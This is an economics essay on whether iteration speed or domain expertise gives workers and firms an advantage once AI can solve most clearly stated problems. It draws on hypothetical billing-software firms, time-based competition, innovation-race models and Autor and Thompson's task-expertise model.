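# Speed or Expertise: What Gives People and Firms an Advantage When AI Can Solve Most Problems

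## What is at stake when machines can solve most problems

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now solve many problems cheaply when someone states them clearly. Competitors can rent the same systems, so the ability to solve such problems gives any one person or company less and less of an advantage. Economists and businesspeople disagree about what gives an advantage instead. Some think it is speed, meaning how quickly someone can try something, see what happens and revise it. Others think it is deep knowledge of a field, and some doubt that either will matter for long.

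Two hypothetical small firms, Dash and Ledger, sell billing software to hospitals. Both rent the same AI system, which writes nearly all their code. Dash releases a new version every day and revises it overnight based on how customers used it, but nobody there has worked in a hospital. Ledger releases a new version once a month. Its founders ran a hospital billing office for fifteen years and know which claims insurers refuse and why.

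Which firm wins probably depends on how soon mistakes show up. If insurers refuse a faulty claim within days, Dash can test about thirty versions while Ledger tests one, and may learn by trial and error what Ledger's founders already know. If faults surface only in an audit two years later, Dash learns very little from testing thirty versions a month. Either firm's lead may also be short. A competitor could copy Dash's product over a weekend, or next year's AI system could match what Ledger's founders know about the insurers' habits.

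### Three questions about who gains

"Who wins?" combines three questions. For people, the question is whether the billing expert earns more than the quick generalist, and by how much. For firms, it is whether Dash outsells Ledger and keeps the profit. The third question is whether human work keeps any market value, such as whether a hospital would still pay for anybody's time once software could do the entire job.

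Human work can keep its value even as experts lose much of their premium. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, models an economy with a stock of problems worth solving and a stock of computing power, in which income goes to whatever is scarce. While computing is scarce, people earn a wage because their time saves computing. If computing is plentiful but every task still needs a person to judge, take responsibility or do something physical, human time becomes scarce. All income then goes to labor and everyone has work, but pay differs less between workers because deep knowledge adds less when everybody has a capable machine for free.

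If the AI works without human involvement and there is more computing power than the problems require, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the right to the problems. In the billing example, that might be the firm holding the hospital's contract, which could prosper while most of its former staff do not.

In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) proposes testing the value of human work by asking whether anyone would miss people if they decided not to go to work today. As long as some necessary tasks need people, those tasks are a bottleneck that limits the whole process, however fast the other tasks become. The value of an extra hour of human work then grows at the same rate as total output. If machines can do every task, an hour of human work is worth only the computing it saves, an amount that stays flat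 however rich the economy becomes.

There may be an exception even then. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes a relational sector, the goods and services that buyers value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, therapy and hospitality. He points to the coffee chain Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. One chain's decision is weak evidence about a whole economy, but it suggests that a machine that makes the same coffee may not fully replace the person who serves it.

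### Why prices follow scarcity

All sides start from much the same rule, which the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast stated in an interview with Imas: "What is scarce tells you where the value will accrue." When one input becomes cheap, the others become the scarce ones. A tool is a substitute for a skill if it lowers the skill's value, and a complement if it raises that value.

In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), Joshua Gans, with Agrawal and Goldfarb, used photography to show how a fall in the price of one input changes demand for others. As computer chips made arithmetic cheap, photography moved from chemistry to arithmetic. Demand rose for the hardware and software in digital cameras, which are used with arithmetic, and fell for film chemicals, which arithmetic replaced.

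An example with invented numbers shows how large the shift can be. Suppose a repair to a hospital's billing system takes nine hours of programming and one hour of checking by a billing specialist. Programmers and specialists can both earn $100 an hour elsewhere, so a repair costs $1,000, and at that price the hospitals in a region buy 100 a month. Then AI starts doing the programming for $10. If specialists still charged $100, a repair would cost $110 and hospitals would want 500 a month. But the region's specialists have only 200 hours a month in total, so hospitals bid up the price until demand falls to 200 repairs, say at $400. After $10 for the AI, the specialist gets $390 for an hour that used to bring in $100. Programmers, who used to be paid $900 per repair, now compete with AI that does the same work for $10.

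The specialists can lose this gain in two ways. Other people may learn hospital billing, and once 500 hours are on offer, the price falls back to $100 an hour. Or the AI may learn to do the check as well, for say $5, and then no hospital will pay a person more than that.

| Situation | Price of a repair | Repairs a month | Value of the programming | Value of the hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
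| Before AI | $1,000 | 100 | $900 | $100 |
| AI programs, specialists are scarce | $400 | 200 | $10 | $390 |
| AI programs, newcomers become specialists | $110 | 500 | $10 | $100 |
| AI programs and checks | $15 | more than 500 | $10 | $5 |

Real labor markets show the same forces. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) lists three things that decide how much workers gain from automation. The first is whether they supply the work that the machine complements. A builder who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see wages fall. The second is how easily newcomers can enter the occupation. Rising house prices in the United States drew in so many new real estate brokers that average broker earnings did not rise. The third is demand for what the workers produce. As productivity and incomes grew, households spent a smaller share of their income on food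 and a larger share on health care.

Most of the disagreement is about which skills are the complements, which the rule does not specify. Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb treated AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. They divided a visit to the doctor into data (X-rays, blood tests), prediction (the diagnosis), judgment (weighing the treatments against the patient's age and family life), action and outcome, and they argued that cheaper prediction would make human judgment more valuable. Readers objected in the comments. The article described self-driving cars as machines that predict what a human driver would do, and one reader asked why a machine could not predict people's ethical judgments in the same way and adopt them. The answer affects whether an hour of the billing specialist's work is worth $390 or $5.

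### The skills in dispute

In a restaurant kitchen, a cook who makes a soup, tastes it and changes the recipe has completed one iteration, a cycle of trying something, seeing the result and revising. Chopping and searing take implementation skill, the ability to carry out a step once you know what it is. Noticing that the soup has too much cream, or that the menu lacks a cheap lunch, takes opportunity judgment, the ability to see what is worth trying or improving next. Payoff judgment is the ability to tell what a result is worth and what to do with it. The owner uses it when deciding not to serve a delicious soup at lunch because it takes forty minutes to make.

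Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) draw these distinctions in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, where their own examples are a product designer and a physician. To support treating problem finding as a separate skill, they quote a 1938 remark by Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld: "The formation of a problem is often more essential than its solution."

Economists use "expertise" to mean knowledge or skill that a valued task requires and few people have. A job can stop requiring expertise and still need workers. Autor contrasts ride-hailing with accounting. Ride-hailing still needs drivers, but with a navigation app they no longer need to know the streets. In accounting, technology took over supporting tasks and left the work that requires expertise.

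People can write down codified knowledge, such as a recipe or a tax table, but they acquire tacit knowledge, such as a baker's feel for dough, only through practice. Older software could follow only written rules, so tacit knowledge seemed safe from automation. As Garicano stresses, AI systems learn from examples and can acquire some tacit knowledge, so it is no longer clearly beyond their reach.

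The return to skill is the extra pay or output that goes with more of a skill. If an experienced plumber earns $40 an hour and a beginner earns $25, the return to that experience is $15 an hour. Suppose two trainee bookkeepers produce equally good accounts with an AI system, but only one can close the books when the system is down. Their performance gap, the difference between them when they work with AI, is zero, but their skill gap, the difference when they work without it, is large. Researchers compare effects across studies using the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread. If a test has an SD of 10 points, a gain of half an SD is 5 points.

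### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Ledger's founders hold jobs, which are bundles of tasks, rather than selling hours of checking one at a time. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) write in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks." In their model, what matters is how much it costs to separate a task from the job. If the cost is low, AI takes the task and the human job narrows. If it is high, AI improves the work but the person stays. Princeton BCF, a finance center at Princeton University, published notes on a talk by Garicano that list several things that can hold a bundle together: a need to synchronize actions, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that nobody can measure separately.

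A list of the tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor forecast of who will lose work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent. If AI takes over document review, a lawyer might spend the day on strategy, serve clients better and attract more of them. Or there might be less legal work to do, and fewer lawyers doing it. Much depends on demand and on whether the remaining tasks need more or less expertise, a question David Autor and Neil Thompson have modeled.

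Bank tellers are the standard hopeful example of how automation affects jobs. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet Autor reports that teller employment rose from about 500,000 to 550,000 between 1980 and 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers turned to selling loans and credit cards. Autor warns against treating this case as typical.

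The remaining tasks can also matter more than before. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one failed step ruins the whole product. If a job has ten steps and nine of them each succeed 90 percent of the time, raising the tenth's success rate from 80 to 90 percent adds about 4 percentage points to the chance that the whole job succeeds. If AI raises the other nine to 99 percent, the same improvement in the tenth adds about 9 points.

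Firms may regroup tasks into different jobs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) identifies two opposing pressures. When AI carries out a series of steps, the worker needs only the skill to check the end result, so one person can hold a broader job. AI can also make it easier to pass work between people, which favors narrower jobs. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that there is little direct evidence so far on how AI regroups tasks within real projects.

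### From "AI can solve it" to a result

Even within a single task, somebody has to choose the problem, pose it, check the answer and act on it. If a hospital manager complains that the heart clinic's claims keep coming back, someone must work out which claims and supply the records before an AI system can solve the problem, then verify the correction and answer for it if it is wrong. Garicano calls the expense of this work the "packaging cost". If a solved task is worth $100 and packaging it costs $80, firms will keep finding such tasks, but if packaging costs $120, they will leave the need unmet even when the solving is free.

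Garicano uses radiology as his example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Demand and pay for radiologists have since reached record highs. Garicano argues that this is because patients and scans vary in practice and legal liability keeps a person in each post. His argument is persuasive for radiology so far, but both liability rules and machines can change.

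In December 2026, AI systems are strongest where a computer can check the answer, above all in coding and mathematics. At the evaluation nonprofit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe abilities that are also becoming harder to measure. Work that calls for judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave models its own everyday work, which requires them to gather context and use tools, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*. None of six models met the group's standard for employees in the latest round, which Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2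 Astra at real work?*

### Four positions

People who argue for speed are often thinking of competition between firms, while people who argue for expertise are often thinking of wages, so they are partly answering different questions. Advocates of speed believe that when problems become easy to solve, the advantage goes to whoever iterates fastest, as Dash does. Advocates of expertise believe that whatever machines cannot do then becomes more valuable, which favors Ledger. Others think speed and judgment depend on each other, because fast iteration helps only when someone can tell what is worth trying and how good the results are. The most skeptical view is that neither advantage lasts, because competitors copy what works, newcomers learn the trade, and AI takes over more of the judgment.

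## The case for speed: whoever tries more, sooner, wins

Dash releases a new version of its billing software every day because nobody there can predict which version hospitals will like. Advocates of speed think every business, including Ledger, is in this position. Someone who has worked in a billing office for fifteen years knows why insurers refuse claims, but perhaps knows much less about which product hospitals will buy next year. If nobody can foresee that, and AI makes each attempt cheap, the firm that makes the most attempts should find a good product before the firm that plans carefully.

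Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, argues from his firm's history that trying things works better than following a grand plan. In *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), a conversation hosted by the venture capital firm Sequoia, he recalled that OpenAI built its language model GPT-3 without knowing what product to make from it. In 2020 it let outside developers use the model, hoping that one of them would find something to build. The only real businesses he remembers from that time sold copywriting. But people loved talking to the model on OpenAI's test page, even though it was terrible at conversation, and this led to ChatGPT. By May 2025 more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. Altman said of strategists who work backward from a grand plan, "I have never seen those people, like, really massively succeed." But OpenAI is one company,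 and we cannot tell from its success how many others experimented just as freely and found nothing.

### Who makes the case

Altman has also offered this argument as general advice. Evans (2025), in *Slow-Walking AI Hazardous to CEO Health, Warns OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, quotes him telling a business conference that when things change quickly, the companies that win are those that iterate fastest, lose the least from their mistakes and learn most quickly. He added that a year earlier he would have said this only to startups, because AI was not yet reliable enough for most uses in large companies.

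Investors have made the case more bluntly. *In Consumer AI, Momentum Is the Moat* (Kim, 2025) argues that consumer AI companies have no moat, meaning something that keeps competitors from taking a firm's customers. The technology changes too quickly for one to form, so "whoever builds first, iterates fastest, and distributes best wins." Pat Grady, a partner at Sequoia, told founders to "go at maximum velocity, all of the time," according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2025*. The next spring, a startup accelerator gave its founders the same message in 886 Studios' *Find Truth Faster* (2026), reasoning that because everyone now has the same tools, only pace can set them apart.

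Andrew Ng, an AI researcher whose company AI Fund co-founds startups, writes in *Hot Tips for Speedy Startups* (2025) that he would pick speed if he had to name one factor behind a startup's success. In his slides for a Stanford course, he suggests that AI makes writing production software perhaps 50 percent faster but building prototypes ten times faster, because prototypes don't have to be reliable or secure. He advises students to build 20 prototypes and see what works.

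All of these people sell AI or invest in young companies, and they offer examples rather than measurements. They also value expertise more than their slogans suggest. Ng recommends trusting a subject expert's gut, because it produces quick decisions that the team can then test. In an interview with Axios, *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), Altman said that people now iterate on ideas faster than they ever could. But he wants to fund founders who deeply understand their users and cannot code at all, which describes Ledger's founders better than Dash's.

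### Speed in place of foresight

The case for speed predates AI. George Stalk of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) developed it in the 1980s as time-based competition, after studying Japanese manufacturers. *Time – The Next Source of Competitive Advantage* (Stalk, 1988) starts with the problem of forecasting demand. A factory that takes months to respond to orders has to guess what customers will want months ahead, and the longer the delay, the less accurate the guess.

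Stalk borrowed a model by Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which orders take 19 weeks to travel from shops to the factory and come back as goods. When demand rises by 10 percent, the factory increases production by 40 percent, finds out too late that it has overshot, and cuts production by 30 percent. The system takes more than a year to settle. Stalk thought managers should shorten the delay instead of asking for better forecasts, as they usually do, because a factory that could deliver overnight would only need to forecast tomorrow's sales.

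His most vivid case is the fight between Honda and Yamaha. In 1981 Yamaha announced a factory that would make it the world's largest motorcycle maker, ahead of Honda. Each company had 60 models. Over the next 18 months Honda introduced or replaced 113 models, while Yamaha made 37 changes. Yamaha's motorcycles began to look old, its dealers ended up with more than a year's stock, and its president publicly conceded defeat. Honda also cut prices and advertised more, so we can't attribute the whole victory to speed.

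Unlike Honda, which already knew how to design a motorcycle, many startups do not yet know what to make. Lesser, Reeves and Goulet, also of BCG, looked back on Stalk's work and wrote that time-based competition had meant doing a predictable set of activities faster, and that companies now had to learn new ones faster. The "lean startup" movement turned this kind of learning into a method. *Why the Lean Start-Up Changes Everything* (Blank, 2013) contrasts founders who write a five-year forecast and build in secret with founders who test, revise and discard hypotheses about their business.

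AI lets founders run such tests side by side. Blank (2026), in *Your Startup Is Probably Dead On Arrival*, describes trying five pricing models, ten messages or twenty versions of a product's screens at the same time. Trying every combination would mean 1,000 versions. Few startups could have built that many by hand, but it is unclear how much better the best of 1,000 would be than the best of ten.

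### The best of many tries

Suppose a shop wants a web page that persuades visitors to sign up. Sign-up rates across designs follow a normal distribution with an average of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so most designs fall near the average and very few fall far from it. The shop measures every design perfectly and keeps the best one.

| Designs tried | Expected best, in SD above average | Sign-up rate of the best design |
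|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8.2% |

The gains shrink quickly. Going from one design to ten adds 1.54 percentage points, the next 90 add 0.97, and the next 900 add only 0.73. When a designer charged $500 a page, 1,000 pages would have cost $500,000, and hardly any shop would have bought that many. If AI makes a page for $1, the last 900 cost $900, and a busy shop would gladly pay that for another 0.73 points. Altman described the same effect when he said, in Evans' account, that trying more times on a hard problem already gives much better answers.

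A novice can make up for missing knowledge by trying more, but the number of tries needed grows faster than the number the expert makes. If an expert's average design is 1 SD better than a novice's, with the same spread, the novice can match one expert design, on average, by making four and keeping the best. Matching the best of ten expert designs takes about 110 tries, and matching the best of 100 takes well over 2,000. So trying more beats expertise when the expert is slow or expensive, but much less often when the expert has the same cheap tools.

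The gains depend on how much the tries vary, so halving the SD would halve every gain in the table. They also shrink when the tries resemble each other. If the correlation between any two of 100 AI-written designs is 0.75, the best of them will be only 1.25 SD above average instead of 2.51. This is a realistic worry, since many people ask the same few AI systems for ideas. The table also assumes perfect checking; with an unreliable test, the apparent winner may just have been lucky.

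### Small gains that compound

A firm can also build each version on the last one, so that its gains multiply. If each cycle improves a product by 2 percent, after 10 cycles the product is 1.22 times as good as it was at the start, and after 50 it is 2.69 times as good. A firm that completes one cycle a week reaches 50 cycles in about a year. A rival that releases four versions in that year would have to improve its product by 28 percent each time to keep up.

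Stalk saw this happen with air conditioners. In 1979, Mitsubishi Electric's heat pump was about as good as American ones. Mitsubishi then improved it every year, though no single change was enormous. It added integrated circuits in 1980, microprocessors and simpler connections in 1981, a more efficient compressor in 1982, sensors in 1983, and an inverter to control the motor's speed in 1984. In 1985, one American manufacturer was still debating whether to use integrated circuits. Because it took four to five years to develop a product, it could not have sold a heat pump with them before 1989 or 1990.

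But a steady 2 percent is a generous assumption, because teams usually make the easy improvements first. If each gain is 5 percent smaller than the one before it (2 percent, then 1.9 percent, and so on), the product is only about 1.44 times as good after 50 cycles, and it will never be 1.5 times as good, however many more cycles the firm completes. Mitsubishi avoided this slowdown partly by bringing in new kinds of parts, which gave its engineers new things to improve.

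### The race to be first

Sometimes whoever succeeds first gets most of the reward, as with a patent. Economists have modeled such races since Glenn Loury in 1979 and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde in 1980. Suppose Dash and one rival are both trying to automate appeals against refused insurance claims. Dash succeeds at a rate *a* and the rival at a rate *b*, where a rate of 1 means one success a year on average. In any short stretch of time, their chances of success are proportional to *a* and *b*, so the chance that Dash succeeds first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The average wait until one of them succeeds is 1/(*a* + *b*) years.

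| Dash's rate | Rival's rate | Chance that Dash wins | Average wait for a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4 months |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 3 months |

Doubling its speed raises Dash's chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3, which is valuable but still leaves a 1/3 chance of losing. If both firms double their speed, their chances return to 1/2 each. Hospitals get the new software three months sooner, but each firm may have spent more for the same odds. In a race between ten equal firms, one that doubles its speed raises its chance from 10 percent to about 18 percent, but loses that gain once the other nine catch up.

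The formula leaves out learning from past failures, so a firm's chance of success is the same each day. If Dash learns from its failures, its rate will rise over time and an early lead in speed could grow. Firms also choose how much to invest, and the effect of an extra rival on that choice depends on how they pay. An extra rival makes each firm invest less in Loury's model, where firms pay once at the start, but more in Lee and Wilde's, where they keep paying until one of them wins.

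Winning may also be worth less when everyone is fast. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models research in which the winner has a monopoly only until the next innovation. AI helps a firm innovate, but it also helps the firm's competitors. If the average time to the next innovation falls from two years to six months, the winner has on average only six months to earn back its costs. Under some conditions, once AI does enough of the research, firms in the model give up ambitious projects for small improvements, because a big success no longer lasts long enough to justify the risk.

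In *AI is the Strategy*, Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) expect AI agents to run much of a company's business and respond to rivals' agents at machine speed. They call this "synthetic competition". Both rates in the formula would then be very high, and neither firm would gain an edge from speed alone.

### Whether rivals can keep up

Speed is therefore an advantage only when rivals are slower and stay slower. The winners Stalk described had such rivals. Atlas Door, an American maker of industrial doors, could fill an order for a custom-made or out-of-stock door in weeks, while the rest of its industry needed almost four months. To match it, a competitor would have had to reorganize its factory, ordering system and shipping. Within ten years Atlas had replaced the leading suppliers at 80 percent of the country's distributors.

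A competitor can rent an AI system immediately. *A two-year moat, copied in two weeks* (Neely, 2026) reports that TypeSafe AI spent two years building a model for making decisions, and the much larger Cloudflare built a copy in two weeks. The head of Cloudflare's AI platform said that the hard part was over once TypeSafe had shown what the product was. Such copying is a problem for anyone who plans to win by experimenting the most. If Dash tests 1,000 versions and releases the best, a rival can copy that one without testing the other 999. Neely grants that trust and switching costs still delay a copycat's revenue.

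Some investors have changed their minds for this reason. Ahmad, a partner at the venture firm 500 Global, writes in *Faster Builds. Faster Erosion* (2026) that each week a competitor released nothing used to widen a startup's lead, but that now a startup may ship a feature in March and see an established company ship its own version in May. Grady, who had urged maximum velocity in 2025, advised founders a year later to build moats starting from the customer, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026*. The investor Tunguz thinks young software companies can outpace incumbents first and build their moats over time, as Slack and GitHub did by growing large before imitators could catch them.

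Advocates can reply that many rivals stay slow even when the tools are available. In his conversation at Sequoia, Altman described large companies where a security council meets once a year to decide which applications employees may use. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) studied A/B testing, in which a website shows different versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results. Relatively few of the startups in the data used it, even though it had drastically cut the cost of testing business ideas and the business press had praised it. Rivals' slow habits can protect a fast firm for a while, though probably not as long as Atlas Door's factories did.

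### Quick feedback and cheap failure

Web design also meets the argument's other conditions, that feedback is fast and reliable and that failure does little harm. A shop with 20,000 visitors a day can show a new page to half of them and know within a day or so whether 6 percent of visitors sign up instead of 5. If the new page does worse, the shop loses some sign-ups and goes back to the old one. The feedback can still mislead, because a page that hides the monthly fee might get more sign-ups in the test and then lose those customers when the first bill arrives.

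Drug trials meet neither condition. Learning whether a drug is safe and works usually takes years of testing on people, and a failure can cost millions of dollars and injure patients. A company also can't improve the molecule halfway through a trial, because a changed molecule is a new drug that needs new tests. With one or two cycles in a decade, gains have little chance to compound, and companies aren't allowed to give patients 100 barely tested drugs to find the best one. Speed helps more before the trials begin. Bazzichi and colleagues describe AI models that rank candidate molecules before expensive testing, so a company can discard thousands of them without harming anyone.

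Most businesses are somewhere between these two. A team selling to consumers can show a prototype to strangers in public places, as Ng does, and hear what they think the same day. He says this is harder with products sold to companies because their buyers are difficult to find, and Dash would have that trouble with hospitals. Makers of physical products have to wait for parts and factories, although Blank says they can now simulate many designs and drop the bad ones before building anything. Altman himself said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* that he likes to spend more time getting to know people before he trusts them to run a hardware project, because hardware has much longer cycles and costlier mistakes than his usual work.

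## The case for expertise: what machines cannot supply gains value

When billing mistakes surface only in an audit years later, Dash learns little from its daily releases, and Ledger's founders have the advantage of already knowing the business. Advocates of expertise expect AI to make such knowledge more valuable. They argue that experts will have more time for the hard parts of their jobs once machines do the easy parts, that much of what experts know isn't written down where an AI system could read it, and that somebody has to understand and vouch for a result before anyone can use it.

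### A job is as hard to enter as its hardest task

The argument about easy and hard parts has the most developed economics behind it. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start with two office jobs. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements by hand, and inventory clerks used to check stock against specifications and compute prices. Computers took over much of both jobs over the same forty years, so one might expect pay to have fallen in both.

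| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent while inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks left for people to do. Accounting clerks mostly lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost tasks like pricing and were left with counting, stocking and weighing, which most adults can do.

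Their model ranks tasks on a single scale of difficulty, and anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. A worker must be able to do every task in their job that machines don't do. Every job also includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and machines can't. Machines take over the other tasks in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest.

Suppose ten people have skill levels from 1 to 10, and a job has seven expert tasks, at levels 1 to 7, and three generic tasks.

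| Machines can do levels | The worker still does | People who qualify | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All ten tasks | 4 of 10 | High |
| 1 to 3 | Levels 4 to 7 and the generic tasks | 4 of 10 | Higher |
| 1 to 6 | Level 7 and the generic tasks | 4 of 10 | Highest |
| 1 to 7 | Only the generic tasks | 10 of 10 | Same as unskilled work |

If each task used to take a tenth of the day, a worker who hands three of them to machines has 43 percent more time for each of the others. She produces more, and she faces no new competition because the job still requires someone at level 7. Her pay keeps rising until machines reach level 7. Then anybody can do the remaining tasks, people move in from other jobs, and her pay drops suddenly to the general rate. In the paper's notation, *I* is the level that machines have reached, and a person with expertise *e* can hold a job whose hardest task is φ if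 the larger of *e* and *I* is at least φ. A small advance in *I* can therefore raise the pay of every expert except those whose level machines have just reached.

The model also assumes that when a job's output gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises. If hospitals wanted only a fixed number of bills, they would need fewer billing experts as each one got faster. This may be part of what happened to accounting clerks. In the model, a job that becomes more expert keeps its workers and shrinks only relative to jobs that have just opened up, yet half a million accounting clerks' jobs disappeared. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employers may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Pay for a skill can therefore rise even as far fewer people are employed to use it.

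### Forty years of American jobs

To test the model on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson needed to measure how expert each task was. They took the US government's descriptions of jobs in 1977 and 2018 and scored the words in them, ignoring what the words meant. Experts tend to have their own short words for things they discuss often and other people rarely mention. "Elasticity" is rare in ordinary reading and almost always signals economics, so it counts as an expert word. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and fiction, so it is a weaker sign of expertise. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks, measured in standard deviations across occupations.

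This measure is crude. In slides for a 2026 lecture on *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson put making beds almost 11 SD below the average and monitoring the arrival and refueling of aircraft about 4 SD above it. Those scores seem sensible, but singing a cappella scores 11 SD above the average. The measure also works badly for managers, whose job descriptions are full of vague phrases like "prepare plans." Some of these errors cancel out over a whole occupation. In 2018, occupations that scored 1 SD higher paid about 36 percent more, or 18 percent more when compared with occupations whose workers had similar schooling.

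Next, Autor and Thompson identified the tasks each occupation had lost and gained, using software that compares the meanings of sentences. File clerks, for example, had stopped operating a keypunch and started entering file numbers into computers. Across 303 occupations, the changes in tasks were correlated with pay and employment as follows.

| Change in an occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
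|---|---|---|
| The average task becomes 0.1 SD more expert | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| The number of tasks grows by 10 percent | +3.3% | +14% |

Pay and employment moved in opposite directions when the expertise a job required changed, as the model predicts, and in the same direction when the amount of work changed. The number of tasks machines take over can't easily explain this pattern on its own. But the effects on pay are modest, and changes in expertise account for only about 4 percent of the variation in wage growth that the other factors leave unexplained. The data also don't show how much of the rise in pay came from the same people earning more and how much from better-paid people moving in, which matters to anyone deciding whether to spend years learning a trade.

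Tasks can also disappear for reasons other than automation, such as imports. So Autor and Thompson calculated how expert each occupation would have become if it had lost all its routine tasks, which computers were especially good at. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks earned similar wages in 1980, but losing every routine task would have made accounting clerks' work about two standard deviations more expert and payroll clerks' work about two less. Pay rose by about 5 percent for each standard deviation of predicted gain in expertise.

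The result for employment is weaker. Across all the occupations in this test, a predicted gain in expertise had almost no effect on the number of jobs. A clear decline appears only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations whose employment collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators. They say these cases run counter to the model, which assumes that every job contains something machines can't do. For someone worried about AI, though, the telephone operators may be the most important case, because machines took over nearly the whole job and the operators did not move on to harder work at higher pay.

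### Which tasks AI will take

We therefore can't use the model to predict whether AI will raise the value of expertise until we know which tasks AI will take. If AI does the programming at Ledger, the founders' knowledge of insurers becomes more valuable, but if AI supplies that knowledge, anyone can do the remaining work. In their slides, Autor and Thompson say that the paper "predicts the past." *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) reaches a similarly conditional result with a different model, in which workers take the problems they can't solve to experts. If AI does the workers' tasks, firms want workers who know more, but if AI replaces the experts, firms can hire workers who know less.

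The early signs are mixed, but more of them point toward less expert jobs. Anthropic's Economic Index reports that people use its AI assistant Claude for tasks that require more education than the average task in the economy. If people stopped doing those tasks, the remaining work would generally require less skill. Travel agents, for example, would stop planning complicated trips but keep selling tickets. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) estimates that AI lowers the expertise required in about half of advertised jobs and raises it in about a quarter. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that pay since 2022 rose where AI took the less specialized tasks, which seems to fit the model at least in part.

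Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) tried to turn the model into a forecast in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*. They asked language models to rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks requires, with and without an AI assistant, then calculated how much more productive each occupation would become and how many more people could enter it. In this calculation, the most expert occupations do very well because AI makes their members much more productive, and so few people are close to qualified that even a much lower barrier lets in few newcomers. Occupations in the upper middle also become more productive, but many more people can enter them, which holds down their pay. Wages at the bottom rise somewhat as workers leave for better jobs. Overall, inequality between occupations increases.

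Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, get a different answer from a model in which people have several separate skills instead of a place in a single ranking. They project that low earners gain more than high earners, and that analytical skill loses value while social skill gains it. They also project that moderate exposure to AI helps workers on average and high exposure harms them. The difference seems to depend largely on whether expertise is one skill or several. A single ranking is a fair approximation if a brilliant analyst is also good at the work AI leaves to people, but she may not be the right person for the job if that work is calming an angry client. Neither forecast is strong evidence, and Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that it is hard to validate a language model's prediction of how AI will change a task.

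### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

We can guess which tasks AI will leave to people by asking what it can't learn. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but we can't say how. Advocates of expertise argue that because language models learn mostly from text, they should lack whatever experts never put into words, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse or a negotiator's sense that the other side is bluffing.

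Computers now recognize faces very well, which weakens this argument. They learned from large numbers of labeled photographs, without anyone explaining the rule to them, so a machine may still be able to learn a skill that people can't describe if there are enough examples of it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes the same point about some thinking tasks, where AI follows implicit rules it learns from huge datasets.

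So it matters more whether anyone has recorded the work than whether anyone can explain it. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) treats tacit knowledge and the abundance of data as separate influences on which jobs AI can automate. Suppose one of Ledger's founders can tell at a glance that the insurer will refuse a claim, but can't explain why. If the hospital has kept 200,000 old claims along with the insurers' replies, an AI system could probably learn to make the same call. The value of the founder's intuition would then pass to whoever owns the archive, probably the hospital or the insurer.

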